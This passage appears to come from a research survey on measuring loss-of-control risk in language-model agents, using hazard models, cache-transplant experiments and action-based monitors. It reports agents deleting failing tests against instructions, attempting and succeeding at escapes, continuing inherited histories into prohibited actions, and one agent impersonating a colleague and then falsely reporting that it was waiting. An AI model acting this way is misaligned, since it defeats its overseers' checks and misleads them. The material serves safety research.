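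p_i = exp(−D_i · (t_i/s)^k)

Here D_i is the task's difficulty and s sets the time scale. The hazard rises during the task if k is above 1 and falls if k is below 1. Any value of k from β upwards can produce the same curve, given a suitable spread of difficulties. If β = 0.8, for example, the hazard within each task could be falling, constant or steeply rising.

Running the same task more than once helps distinguish the two explanations. In the earlier example, 60.8% of runs get through the first three steps under either explanation. If the risk belongs to the task, so that half the tasks are always safe, two runs of the same task both get through in 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.216², or about 52%, of cases. If all tasks are alike and each run changes independently, both get through in 0.608², or about 37%, of cases. Zhao's method uses this kind of agreement between runs to estimate k. It would fail if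 each run acquired its own fixed risk, say through an unlucky first move, because two runs of the same task would then be independent and both would again get through in about 37% of cases.

Zhao applied the method to METR's data and found no evidence that hazards fall within tasks. In the older of two data releases, the estimates pointed to a rise for all five of the strongest models. In the newer one, they pointed to a rise for three of the five strongest models for which Zhao could compare runs made at different times.

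These estimates assume that the first steps of a long task are as hard as they would be if they were the whole task, which Zhao calls the prefix assumption. Zhao tested it with chains of arithmetic. The model receives a starting number and two lists, and at each step it multiplies the latest result by an entry from one list and adds an entry from the other. The first 24 steps of a 48-step chain are identical to a 24-step chain. In the first experiment, Qwen3-8B got all 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs of the short chain, but got the first 24 steps right in only 573 of 800 runs of the long one.

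Three more experiments gave the same kind of result. One of them used another model, gpt-oss-20b, and the gap was 31.5 percentage points. In one of the Qwen tests, the failure rate on steps 19 to 24 was 1.8% when the chain ended at step 24 and 13.4% when it continued to step 48. The longer lists in the prompt accounted for most of the effect on Qwen and about half of it on gpt-oss-20b.

Each of these runs was a single model call, so nothing carried over from one call to another, but the risk at a given step still depended on how much text surrounded it. A curve that pools tasks of different lengths therefore mixes the effect of getting further into a task with the effect of a longer input.

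Zhao also gave Qwen the second half of the chain as a new task, starting from the correct result of step 24. Qwen's error rate fell back to about the level of the short chain. The new prompt had shorter lists and none of the model's earlier reasoning. Either difference could explain the drop, which resembles recovery from fatigue, and the experiment did not separate their effects.

### When a run can end in several ways

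In the marshmallow game an early exit is always the same event. A real agent may break out of its limits, but it may also finish the job, or give up and ask for help. Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, gives each of these endings its own hazard. At attempt t, let s_t be the chance of completing the task within the rules, g_t the chance of stopping safely and e_t the chance of escape, meaning an action with an effect outside the permitted scope. If h_t is their sum, the probability of escape within K attempts is

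F_E(K) = Σ_{t=1}^{K} e_t · Π_{j<t} (1 − h_j)

Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of escaping and a 10% chance of completing its task at each attempt. Within ten attempts, 44.6% of runs end in escape. A Kaplan-Meier analysis that treated completed runs as censored would give 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65.1%, which is the share that would escape if no run ever completed its task.

Bouke also splits the escape hazard into two parts:

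e_t = a_t · b_t

The agent tries something forbidden with probability a_t, and the attempt succeeds in the environment with probability b_t. The escape hazard is the product of the two. If a_t stays at 0.10 while b_t rises from 0.5 to 1, perhaps because the agent has found a working password, the hazard doubles even though the agent is no more likely to try. In one study that Bouke cites, a model attempted prohibited actions in 82% of runs and succeeded in 41%, so a curve of successes alone would have missed half the runs with an attempt. Bouke cautions that the split does not neatly separate agent from environment, because what an agent tries depends on what it has found and what has already been blocked.

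Few evaluations record enough to make these distinctions. Bouke audited 102 of them and found that only 11 fully distinguished blocked attempts from successful ones, while 79 did not separate running out of attempts from failing. Ninety did not state whether the agent knew how many attempts it had. An agent that knows its limit may behave differently as the limit approaches, so hazards measured under one limit may not apply under another. The marshmallow agents knew their limit because every reminder gave the minute out of 20.

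### A mood with a known carrier

*Controlling Long-Horizon Behavior in Language Model Agents with Explicit State Dynamics* (Subaharan, 2026) describes an agent with something like a mood, stored outside the model. The harness stores three numbers for how positive, how excited and how dominant the agent is. After each turn, a simple word-based program scores the emotional tone of the latest exchange, and the harness updates the numbers and describes them in the next prompt. The model is a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5.

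With a for the stored mood, â for the latest reading and u for the speed at which the mood is changing, the update is

u_{t+1} = μ·u_t + (1 − μ)(â_t − a_t)
a_{t+1} = a_t + u_{t+1}

The number μ sets the inertia. Suppose the mood is at −0.5 and has been falling by 0.2 per turn when a friendly message arrives with a score of +0.5. With μ = 0, the mood jumps to +0.5. With μ = 0.8, it rises only to −0.46, and with μ = 0.95, it keeps falling, to −0.64.

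Subaharan ran the same 25-turn conversation five times for each setting. The conversation became hostile at turn 6 and conciliatory at turn 14. Subaharan measured path dependence as the area between the mood's path down and its path back up, and counted the mood as recovered if it became positive after its lowest point.

| Setting | Path dependence | Runs that recovered |
|---|---|---|
| No stored mood | 0 | 0 of 5 |
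| Stored mood, μ = 0 | 4.36 | 5 of 5 |
| Stored mood, μ = 0.8 | 6.85 | 5 of 5 |
| Stored mood, μ = 0.95 | 21.19 | 0 of 5 |

Path dependence grew with inertia, and the agent with the highest inertia was still in a bad mood when the conversation ended. As Subaharan points out, the zero in the first row holds by construction, because that agent's mood is just the latest reading. The other figures also describe the stored numbers, which follow from the update rule and the tone of the conversation, so they are weak evidence about how the model's writing changed. In a separate check, Subaharan gave the model the same request with different mood settings and saw differences in tone and assertiveness.

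Still, the experiment is useful because the carrier is known. Three numbers in the harness pass from one call to the next, and the model receives them as a line of text. They are part of the history it is given, so this agent has no carried state by the definition in the previous section. Someone who saw only the plotted mood might mistakenly think that the model was holding a grudge.

### What risk curves are good for

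A behavioural risk curve shows when failures happen, which is often what a developer needs to know. An agent that fails mostly at its first decision needs a different safeguard from one that fails in the last few minutes, whatever causes the failures.

Risk curves can also measure the effect of a deliberate change to the prompt. In the Gemini study, 77.6% of agents waited until the end when the self-questioning tool was optional and 74.1% when it was compulsory. Bartlett and colleagues recommend differences in such percentages, or in restricted mean survival time, over hazard ratios because the differences are easier to interpret correctly.

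A developer can use Bouke's model to set a limit on attempts from the hazards. If each attempt has a 1% chance of escape and a 5% chance of any ending, the total risk of escape is 4.5% over five attempts and 5.3% over six. The calculation assumes that the hazards stay constant and do not depend on the limit.

Risk curves can also be used for early warning. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025) fits a survival model to conversations in which a language model eventually contradicts itself. Sudden changes of topic raised the risk sharply, while gradual changes were associated with longer consistent stretches. A monitor based on the survival model flagged most failing conversations several turns in advance, with a modest number of false alarms. Such a monitor has to predict failure reliably, but it doesn't have to identify the cause.

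Step-by-step logs allow a somewhat deeper analysis. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) sorts each step of a run into a category, such as planning or reading a tool result, and estimates how often agents move from one category to another. In tests on seven simulated agent systems, the resulting model predicted the success curves of runs that were not used to fit it to within 5.3 percentage points.

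The method includes a check for memory, which tests whether the previous category helps predict the next one once the current category is known. A positive result does not by itself show that the agent has hidden state, because the categories leave out nearly all of the text the agent reads, and whatever it seems to remember could well be in the transcript. According to the paper, its model is also not meant to recover every hidden state of an agent or its surroundings.

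## How can a carrier of state be identified?

An experimenter can tell the agent that reads the minute from the one with a hidden counter by changing either the minute or the counter while holding the other fixed. With a real agent, the experimenter can change either the text it reads or any internal state that earlier calls left on the server.

When its tests fail for the fifth time, the coding agent from the earlier example deletes them in 25% of runs, against its instructions.

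### Replaying the record

The simplest test is to send the logged input to a fresh process running the same model with an empty cache, so that only the text carries over from the earlier calls. If the new process also deletes the tests about 25% of the time, the logged text is enough to produce the risk. If the rate falls to 10%, something outside the logged text matters. That could be internal state, but it could also be a gap in the log, a missing file or a different server setting.

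Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AGENT-RISK*, replayed logged runs of an agent using the same inputs and random seeds (the numbers that determine the random choices in sampling), and the same model reproduced every run. They list the server's configuration among the inputs because the way a server groups requests can change the output.

Their work also shows why a replay must restore the agent's files. In one experiment, an agent worked for up to seven steps, then a second agent with a fresh context took over its workspace. The second agent broke the rules in 11.5% of these relays. The rate was 17.8% when it started in a clean workspace and about 11.8% when it started from a saved copy of the first agent's workspace. Anyone who restored only the conversation could have mistaken the effect of the files for an effect of internal state.

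Another option is to give the history to a different model, which cannot contain anything the first model left behind. If it also breaks the rule more often after five failures than after none, the text alone can raise the risk. If it doesn't, the result is hard to interpret, because two models can respond differently to the same text. When Zhao and colleagues replayed 99 logged runs with a new model, it reproduced none of them.

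### Swapping the whole cache also swaps the text

A replay removes leftover state. In a transplant, the experimenter instead copies internal state from a donor run into a recipient run and observes whether the recipient then behaves like the donor. Copying the whole KV cache provides almost no evidence about carried state.

A transformer reads earlier text through the keys and values in its cache. If the donor's history contains five failed tests and the recipient's contains none, copying the cache gives the recipient access to all five failures. The recipient will then behave like the donor even if every call rebuilds its state from the text.

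The words are often easy to recover from the cache. *Translating KV Caches Between Hybrid-Attention Language Models* (2026) reports a test of applying a linear formula to the cached numbers for one token from a single layer, then searching the vocabulary for the closest match. This typically identified the right token 50% to 80% of the time, and always in the first layer of one model.

A full swap is still useful for checking the copying procedure. If the recipient doesn't behave like the donor even with the donor's entire cache, the procedure is probably faulty. *SCIT* (Ding, Huang and Yang, 2026), a protocol for finding which part of a cache carries a calculation, treats the full swap as an upper bound on the effect of swapping any smaller part.

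### The same text with a different past

A more informative experiment keeps the retained text identical and varies only what the model had read when it computed the cache. *Context or Knowledge* (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) does this with short factual questions. A model reads a one-sentence document, answers a question and must then say whether its answer came from the document or from its own knowledge. Asked for the capital of France, it answers "Paris" whether the document gives the answer or describes snow on the hills. The question and answer contain the same tokens in both runs, but the model computed their cache entries after reading different documents.

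Afendulev and colleagues copied the entries for the question and answer from one run (the donor) into another (the recipient), leaving the recipient's document in place. The model's account of its source then matched the donor run in every eligible case. The question and answer were worded identically in both runs, so the wording cannot explain the change.

They also tested the reverse, editing the history while keeping the later state. After the model had answered, they replaced the document's entries with those of another document and kept the entries for the question and answer. The model could quote the new document, but its account of the source did not change. With the coding agent, an experimenter could replace the entries for the failed test reports with entries for successful ones and keep all later entries. If the agent stops deleting tests, it was relying on the reports themselves.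 If it continues, the later entries may be carrying the effect of the original reports.

A third method recomputes the model's state without changing the text. *MEMENTO* (2026) describes a model that writes a block of reasoning, summarises it and then loses access to the block. With the summary's wording unchanged, the experimenters either keep its cache entries, which the model computed while it still had access to the block, or discard the cache and recompute it from the prompt and summaries alone.

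Deleting only the block's own entries would not remove its influence on later entries, as *Thinking Outside the Box* (2026) found in a related setting. *Memory as a cache* (2026) points out that an ordinary transformer has to process the remaining context again to remove that influence.

The final step is to put the original entries back. If violations fall from 25% to 10% after rebuilding and return to 25% after restoration, an unrelated change is much less likely to have caused the fall. If they stay at 10%, the experimenter should look for something else that changed, such as a file or a server setting.

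### A worked example

Suppose the harness deletes the agent's reasoning about the failed tests, but the server keeps the entries it computed for the text that followed. A researcher pauses 400 runs just before the next call and continues each one twice, once with its original cache and once with a cache rebuilt from the remaining text. With the original cache, 100 runs delete the tests, and with the rebuilt cache, 40 do. The estimated effect is

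δ = P(violation | same text, original cache) − P(violation | same text, rebuilt cache) = 0.25 − 0.10 = 0.15

The two continuations of a run share a history, so the researcher should compare them in pairs:

| Outcome of the pair | Runs |
|---|---|
| Violation with both caches | 24 |
| Violation only with the original cache | 76 |
| Violation only with the rebuilt cache | 16 |
| No violation with either | 284 |

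If n is the number of runs, and b and c are the numbers with a violation only under the original or only under the rebuilt cache, the standard error of the difference is

SE = √[(b + c)/n − ((b − c)/n)²] / √n

With b = 76, c = 16 and n = 400, the standard error is about 0.023. The 95% confidence interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or 10.5 to 19.5 percentage points. If the experiment passes the controls described below, the agent has carried state as defined earlier. The remaining text accounts for a 10% risk, and the original cache adds another 15 percentage points.

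Now suppose 100 runs delete the tests with each cache, and 46 pairs differ in each direction. The estimated effect is zero, with an interval from −4.7 to +4.7 points. The remaining text is then enough to produce roughly the whole 25% risk, and the researcher can rule out an average effect of more than about five points. An effect of two points could still exist, but detecting it would take more runs.

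The sample size here is the number of runs. If each of 400 runs per condition continues for another 20 calls, the researcher has 8,000 calls per condition but still only 400 independent histories, because calls in the same run tend to resemble one another. Repeated continuations from the same history also tend to resemble one another. With 40 histories and ten pairs of continuations from each, the researcher should therefore average the difference within each history and calculate the interval from those 40 averages.

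A bootstrap is another way to do this. A computer draws whole runs at random from the sample, with replacement, and recalculates the difference thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results forms the interval.

Imperfect restoration adds an error that more runs cannot remove. Zhao and colleagues prove that if restoration shifts no event's probability by more than two percentage points from its live value, the measured violation rate can be wrong by at most two points. An error of that size could not explain a 15-point effect, but it might entirely explain a one-point effect.

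### Controls

Transplanting state can disturb a model regardless of what the state contains. One check is to remove a run's own state and put it back, which should change nothing. Another is to transplant state from a different run in the same condition, such as one in which the deleted reasoning also concerned five failures. In the experiment by Afendulev and colleagues, neither procedure changed any of the models' answers about their sources.

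Transplanting state from an unrelated run tests whether the content of the state matters. If state from a run about holiday bookings also raises the coding agent's violation rate from 10% to 25%, the transplant is probably just disrupting the model. *LatentPort* (2026) describes this kind of control in a transfer of internal state from one model to another. State from the correct document improved the receiving model's predictions by 0.948 nats per token compared with state from the wrong document, making the correct next token about 2.6 times as probable on average.

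Ding and colleagues use more specific controls in arithmetic problems. In their example, Alice has 7 red and 8 blue balls and gives away 2 red ones, leaving 13. The donor problem leaves 11 red balls. If the transplant moves that number into Alice's problem, the answer should become 11 + 8, or 19. Some control donors have the same target answer but reach it by a different calculation, which shows whether the transplant moved the intermediate number or only a finished answer.

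They count a part of the cache as a carrier only if transplanting it produces the expected answer at least 80% of the time, while transplanting the main competing part does so at most 25% of the time. They also call the part necessary only if corrupting it lowers the rate of the model's original answer by at least 50 percentage points, and corrupting other parts lowers that rate much less.

A transformer's calculations depend on each token's position, so changing the length of a text can affect the result. Afendulev and colleagues gave the documents for each question equal numbers of tokens, so the question and answer always occupied the same positions. Deleting text before a rebuild can shift the remaining text to earlier positions, and the experimenter should either preserve the old position numbers or test the effect of the shift separately.

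Both conditions also need the same decoding method, either always choosing the most probable token or sampling with the same settings and seeds.

Tests for a carrier of state need to account for numerical noise. In *Stage-Replay Divergence Follows the KV Cache*, Lorup (2026) compared caches left by normal generation with caches rebuilt in one pass from the same complete text, using 200 science questions and always selecting the most probable token. Repeating either method gave identical results, but the two methods led to different continuations on 166 questions in 16-bit arithmetic and on none in 32-bit arithmetic.

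A researcher who relied only on repeated rebuilds would have seen no sign of noise and could have mistaken the 166 differences for carried state. The differences also had little net effect on accuracy. The model answered 93 questions correctly with the original caches and 95 with the rebuilt ones.

Lorup's results suggest that the problem can be avoided by repeating the experiment in 32-bit arithmetic or by rebuilding the cache one token at a time. Rebuilding it this way reproduced the original cache exactly in all 12 cases Lorup compared directly. It would also help to add a third condition to the worked example, in which the cache is rebuilt with the deleted reasoning included and then only that reasoning's entries are removed. This should bring the violation rate back to 25%.

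### Transfer and rescue in a number-choosing task

Huang and Liu (2026), in *When Every Choice Is Correct*, traced the effect of changing a model's internal state while the visible text stayed the same. They asked Qwen3-4B to pick an integer from 1 to 30, so any number in that range was correct. For one wording of the request, the model chose 17. When they changed the activation of a single neuron just before the answer began, it chose 15.

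Both answers begin with 1, so the two runs had identical text when the model chose the second digit. Huang and Liu had stopped editing the neuron before the model processed the 1. The effect of the edit could therefore persist only through the cache entries for the position before the answer, and only in the last six layers, because the neuron's output cannot affect earlier layers.

They measured the preference between the possible second digits as

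m = log P(7) − log P(5)

Without the edit, m was +0.390, so 7 was about 1.5 times as likely as 5. With the edit, m was −0.030, so 5 was slightly more likely.

Huang and Liu then exchanged cache entries in both directions. In "transfer", they put entries from the edited run into the unedited one to see whether the preference would move towards 5. In "rescue", they put entries from the unedited run into the edited one to see whether the preference would move back towards 7. Exchanging all the affected entries reproduced the other run exactly, which they treat as a check on the procedure because a full exchange has to work in this setting. Re-inserting a run's own entries changed nothing, and neither did exchanging entries at the previous position, which the edit had not affected.

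Exchanging only part of the cache showed where most of the effect lay. The middle two of the six layers carried about 68% of it:

| Cache used for the second digit | m | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | +0.390 | 17 |
| Unedited, with two layers from the edited run | +0.104 | 17 |
| Edited | −0.030 | 15 |
| Edited, with two layers from the unedited run | +0.257 | 17 |

Rescue and transfer moved m by nearly the same amount, but only rescue changed the answer. In the edited run, m was just below zero, so a small increase restored 17, whereas in the unedited run m started much further from zero. Counting only changed answers would have suggested that these layers could rescue the original choice but not transfer the new one. Within the two layers, exchanging only the values produced about 54% of the full effect, and exchanging only the keys produced about 14%.

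This is good evidence that a past change in internal state can affect a later token through the cache when the visible text is identical. However, Huang and Liu chose this wording because it was the only one of 199 measured conditions in which the preferred answer changed. With another wording, a slightly stronger edit lowered m only from 10.93 to 10.57, and the model still answered 17.

The edit was also artificial. When Huang and Liu instead set the neuron to values recorded under a different instruction, the model's choices moved very little towards those it made under that instruction, with the gap shrinking by an average of at most 1.7% in the three models they tested. The experiment took place within a single answer, so it doesn't show that state survives from one model call to the next.

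### Why decoding a state is not enough

As the file-moving task showed, a model can have information it does not act on. Wu and Shomali (2026), in *Written as a Record, Read as an Address*, compared what a cache contains with what a model uses. They gave models descriptions of what several boxes contained, followed by a sentence such as "Swap the contents of Box F and Box B". They then hid the descriptions and asked what was in one of the boxes. The swap sentence doesn't name any items, but the model had computed that sentence's cache entries after reading the descriptions.

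The original models answered correctly in at most 6% of cases. Wu and Shomali then trained a small set of extra weights that changed how the model read the cache but not the cache's contents. Accuracy rose to between 75% and 100%. The cache already contained the information, but the original models could rarely retrieve it to answer the question.

Dai and Fan (2026), in *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, found a similar gap when models counted identical items. A linear readout could recover the running count from the model's state at the last token of the prompt, but changing that state along the readout's direction almost never changed the model's answer.

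A larger transplant did have an effect. Dai and Fan replaced the internal states for the last 8 to 12 items with those from a donor sequence with a different count, without changing the text. One model, gpt-oss-20b, then continued exactly from the donor's count in 10 of 13 cases. Re-inserting the original state or using a donor with the same count had no effect.

In a related task, a model had to track objects as they changed places. A transplant could change where the model said the objects were, but when it reasoned in writing before answering, it reviewed the history and undid the effect in 38 of 39 cases. A transplant experiment on an agent should therefore include a condition in which the agent acts immediately, because its reasoning may otherwise erase the transplanted state before that state can affect an action.

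Changing behaviour by force can also mislead. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, studied an internal feature that earlier researchers had linked to a model's refusal to answer questions about unfamiliar people and things. Pushing the feature far above its usual range made the model decline to answer, but values from ordinary inputs had little effect. They recommend copying naturally occurring values between matched inputs and comparing the effect with the natural difference in behaviour:

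installation = (rate after adding the donor's value − original low rate) / natural difference
removal = (original high rate − rate after replacing the value) / natural difference

Suppose the coding agent deletes the tests in 10% of calm runs and 25% of strained runs, a natural difference of 15 points. If copying a strained value into calm runs raises their deletion rate to 22%, installation is 12/15, or 0.8. If copying a calm value into strained runs lowers their deletion rate only to 19%, removal is 6/15, or 0.4.

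The two results can differ because the same information may exist in several places. Replacing one copy then has little effect, since the others still work. Che and Li therefore add a rescue test, in which they disrupt an earlier part of the model, restore the feature further on and measure how much of the behaviour returns. With duplicate copies, rescue can work well even when removal has little effect. If the behaviour needs several parts at once, removing one can stop it, but restoring one may not bring it back. Che and Li use the larger of the removal and rescue results to measure how much the model relies on the feature.

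### Ranking the evidence

The table ranks evidence that an agent has carried state, from weakest to strongest.

| Evidence | What it supports | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Risk curve | Failures become more or less common during a run | Whether text, internal state or differences between runs are responsible |
| Probe that decodes a state | The information is present | Whether the model uses it, and whether the text also supplies it |
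| Replay in a fresh process gives a different rate | Something beyond the logged text matters | Whether it is internal state, a missing record, a file or a server setting |
| Artificial change to internal state alters behaviour | The model can respond to such a state | Whether ordinary runs ever produce it |
| Cache rebuilt from identical text gives a different rate, with controls | The cache's past affects behaviour | Which entries matter |
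| Two-way transplant between natural runs with identical retained text, with controls | Behaviour follows the transplanted state | Whether that state survives between calls |
| The same transplant across a real call boundary | This agent has carried state | Whether other agents do |
| Replication with other models and tasks | Carried state is not peculiar to one system | How often it matters in everyday use |

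Huang and Liu combined an artificial change with careful transplants, but within a single answer. Afendulev and colleagues used states from natural runs and made their changes between an answer and the next question, where a call boundary would fall. However, they kept the cache in place themselves. In a deployed agent, the harness resends the text and the server determines which cache entries to reuse, so a state that matters in an experiment may not survive to the next call.

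Evidence against carried state can be much easier to obtain. If a fresh process given the logged text produces the same violation rate as the original, with a narrow confidence interval, carried state can account for little of that rate. Customers of a closed model can run this test, but transplants require access to the model's internal state.

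## Can the written history alone produce the risk?

If the text an agent reads makes it riskier, a different model that reads the same text will often become riskier too. In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) gave several models the unfinished work of an agent that was about to break a rule and told them to continue it.

### Continuing another model's run

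The RogueHandoff-20 benchmark has 20 scenarios in areas such as incident response, refunds and medical communication. In each one, the agent has two tools for inspecting the situation, one that carries out a prohibited action and one that resolves the problem safely.

A version of Qwen with weakened refusals wrote the histories. It received a harmful request, used both inspection tools and wrote the call for the prohibited action. Wu and colleagues froze the record before that call ran. They gave it to a recipient model as if it were the recipient's own earlier work, with the message "Continue".

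For comparison, each recipient also received a legitimate task in the same scenario and, separately, the harmful request with no earlier work. An action counted as harmful only if the recipient itself carried it out, according to a log it could not alter. The table shows the share of the 20 scenarios in which each recipient took a harmful action.

| Recipient | Legitimate task | Direct harmful request | Inherited history | Rise over direct request |
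|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 90% | 95% | 5 points |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 5% | 40% | 85% | 45 points |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0% | 10% | 40% | 30 points |
| GLM-5.3 | 0% | 20% | 55% | 35 points |

The last column compares each scenario's outcome with the inherited history to its outcome with the direct request. In nine scenarios, DeepSeek caused harm with the history but not with the direct request. The reverse never happened, so its harm rate rose by 9/20. If the history made no difference, the probability that all nine would differ in the same direction would be 2 × 0.5⁹, or about 0.4%. The evidence is weaker for GLM-5.3-Flash, where seven scenarios differed in one direction and one in the other. Qwen already obeyed nearly every direct request, so its rate had little room to rise.

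The DeepSeek and GLM models did not run during the earlier work, and they could not have used Qwen's cache. The earlier tool calls only read information, so they left the service in the same condition as in the direct-request runs. The rise over the direct request must therefore come from the record.

However, Wu and colleagues changed several things about the record at once. The inherited history contained evidence from the inspections, reasoning and a complete command, and it placed the harmful request further back. In a follow-up, they cut the histories off after roughly a quarter, a half or three-quarters of the agent's output. GLM-5.3-Flash then caused harm in one, four and one of the 20 scenarios, respectively, compared with eight with the full history. All six cases came from the 22 shortened histories that happened to end with a complete tool call, and none from the 38 that broke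 off during reasoning or ordinary text.

DeepSeek caused no harm with any of the shortened histories, but it did not finish any of these tasks safely either, because it timed out or left them unresolved. A complete command may influence a recipient more than a longer stretch of unfinished reasoning, but the experiment did not vary the two independently.

The wording of a record can matter even when it reveals the same facts. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, froze 319 runs in which an agent had entered a wrong value in a planning grid. Two other models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, then took over. They got 66% of the next few entries right when a note identified the mistake and gave the correct value, and 51% when the note was uninformative but the same length. When Pakhomov and colleagues instead rewrote the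 record so that the earlier agent seemed to have entered the correct value, the share fell from 50% to 44%. The grid still contained the wrong value, and the new models may have thought that part of the work was finished.

### Injected errors and errors that follow errors

The histories in RogueHandoff-20 contain an explicit request to do harm. When an agent grows less reliable over an ordinary task, its record contains no such request but may contain many of the agent's own mistakes.

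In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Sinha, Arun and colleagues studied this with a running sum. A model receives a dictionary that assigns numbers to common words. At each turn, it receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to the total. If "apple" is 12 and "chair" is −5, the total goes from 0 to 12 and then to 7.

A model that got each turn right with a constant probability p would complete t turns without an error with probability pᵗ. At 99% accuracy, this probability would fall to one half after

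ln(0.5) / ln(0.99) ≈ 69 turns

Qwen3-32B, the best model in this experiment, was nearly perfect on the first turn, but fewer than half of its runs were still error-free by turn 15. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on. Sinha and colleagues judged each turn by whether the model had updated its previous total correctly, so an early mistake did not make every later answer wrong.

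The fall in accuracy could come from the conversation's growing length or from the mistakes in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with prepared ones and varied how many were wrong. When all the earlier answers were correct, accuracy at turn 100 was still below its starting level, which they attribute to length. Accuracy fell further as they added more errors.

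The experimenters set the error rate themselves, so the result is causal. The mistakes in the history were not the models' own, so an internal trace of making them could not explain the drop. Larger models were just as susceptible, but the earlier errors did not affect models that reasoned in writing before answering.

*Pigeonholing* (2026) also places wrong answers in the model's earlier turns. Over 50 attempts at each problem, Gemma 2 9B's accuracy without these errors correlated at only 0.30 with its accuracy after two errors, and at about zero after ten. After ten errors, the model was no more likely to solve the problems it usually got right than those it usually got wrong. On a different benchmark, the correlation for Gemini 2.5 Pro after two errors was 0.73, so the effect varies a great deal between models.

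Some tasks depend on the written history more than others. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports an experiment in which a model kept a written counter while processing a new item at each step. Inserting blocks of text disrupted the counter, which the model had to read back from its own earlier output, far more than it disrupted the work on the current item.

Evidence from ordinary runs is harder to interpret. In *Capable but Unreliable*, Lee (2026) analysed about 7,000 runs by 22 models on 108 tasks. For each task, Lee identified the tools used in most successful runs and counted any call to another tool as a deviation. The overall deviation rate was 18.1%, and a call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be a deviation if the previous call was one.

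Lee describes this as self-reinforcing drift. The calculation compares calls within the same run, so it accounts for some runs being more prone to deviations than others, but not for changes in the work during a run.

Suppose a run has long routine stretches, in which 5% of calls are deviations, and equally long awkward stretches, in which 45% are. Within each stretch, one call has no influence on the next. Even without reinforcement, a deviation will be followed by another deviation 41% of the time, while a usual call will be followed by a deviation only about 20% of the time. This 21-point gap arises because most deviations occur in the awkward stretches.

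Lee acknowledges that an unobserved difference between runs could also explain why successful ones stay closer to the usual tools. Lee proposes pausing runs three-quarters of the way through and making two copies of each. One copy would continue as before, while the other would return to the usual sequence of tools or receive a prompt to use them.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examines how mistakes persist in the record. Claude read 95 failed runs in full and marked where each error began. The median error began 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it.

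In one reported case, an agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner for the location of some code. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else and then spent 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. These reports could have been enough to keep the false belief going, but nobody edited the record and reran the agent, so the case does not establish this.

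### The cost of a long history

In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, Şenol (2026) compares models given their full history with models given a short, correct summary. Over 100 turns, a user reports changes to something like a warehouse's stock or a project's budget, and asks a question at each turn. If warehouse B has just received 40 crates, the next question might be how many it now holds. An ordinary program tracks the true figures and computes the right answer.

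In one condition, the model sees the whole conversation, including its own earlier answers. In the other, it sees only the current message and a summary of the true figures, which the program has prepared. Şenol ran 30 conversations per model in each condition and measured the share of correct answers:

| Model | Full history, turns 1–5 | Full history, turns 21–100 | Verified summary, turns 21–100 |
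|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 61% | 9% | 65% |
| Llama 3 70B | 60% | 11% | 69% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 61% | 8% | 71% |

In conversations where the questions stayed easy throughout, accuracy after turn 20 was 10–14% with the full history and 82–86% with the summary, so harder questions do not explain the fall.

Accuracy did not collapse with the summary, although both conditions ran for 100 consecutive turns, so the number of calls is not enough to cause the decline. If models got worse with each call, like the hypothetical agent with the hidden counter, accuracy should have collapsed in both conditions.

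The comparison does not identify the cause, because the summary changes several things at once. It shortens the input, removes the model's earlier answers and supplies the correct figures. It also changes the prompt near the beginning, which would prevent a server from reusing most of the old cache. Şenol therefore presents the summary as a test of a remedy, not of a mechanism.

Another of Şenol's experiments changes only whether the model receives its own earlier replies. The user reveals each of 48 maths problems piece by piece over four to nine turns, and the model always receives all the user's messages so far. GPT-4o-mini solved 43 problems without its earlier replies and 33 with them. Mistral-7B solved 17 without them and 3 with them. Llama 4 Scout solved 46 without them and 41 with them, a difference that could be due to chance.

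When the conversation included Mistral's earlier replies, its last reply was often still that it needed more information, although the conversation by then contained everything required. Its earlier replies had given the same answer, and they were now in the text for it to continue. Leaving out the replies also shortened the conversation, so their content may not explain the whole difference.

This kind of failure can be hard to notice from the replies alone. In the 100-turn task, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy with the full history fell to 8% in the last 20 turns, while repeated answers to the same question became slightly more alike. Şenol found no measure of consistency or coherence that gave a reliable early warning across models.

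### Computing risk from the log

Some monitors estimate risk from an agent's actions, without looking at what happens inside the model. SafetyDrift, which Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) present in *SAFETYDRIFT*, follows three properties of a run:

- the most sensitive data the agent has seen, on a five-point scale from none to credentials
- the most powerful kind of tool it has used, which can be reading, writing files, running code or using the network
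- whether its actions are fully, partly or not reversible

These give 5 × 4 × 3, or 60, possible states. After each action, the monitor updates the state by the rule

(d, t, r) → (max(d, d′), max(t, t′), r′)

Here d, t and r are the current values for data, tools and reversibility, and d′, t′ and r′ are the new action's values. The values for data and tools can rise but never fall. Twelve rules then map each state to one of five risk levels: safe, mild, elevated, critical or violated.

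Take an agent that has to summarise customer feedback and share it with a team. Its states might develop like this:

| Action | Data seen | Most powerful tool | Reversible? | Risk level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searches an internal database | Internal | Reading | Fully | Safe |
| Reads customers' emails | Sensitive | Reading | Fully | Mild |
| Saves the emails in a working file | Sensitive | Writing files | Fully | Mild |
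| Emails a summary through an outside service | Sensitive | Network | No | Violated |

To predict what comes next, Dhodapkar and Pishori counted how often each risk level followed each other level in 285 runs, most or all of them by Claude Sonnet. From "mild", the next level was mild again 74% of the time, elevated 13% and violated 13%. From "elevated", it was violated 7% of the time. The chance that an agent now at "mild" reaches a violation within two steps is therefore

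0.13 + 0.74 × 0.13 + 0.13 × 0.07 ≈ 0.24

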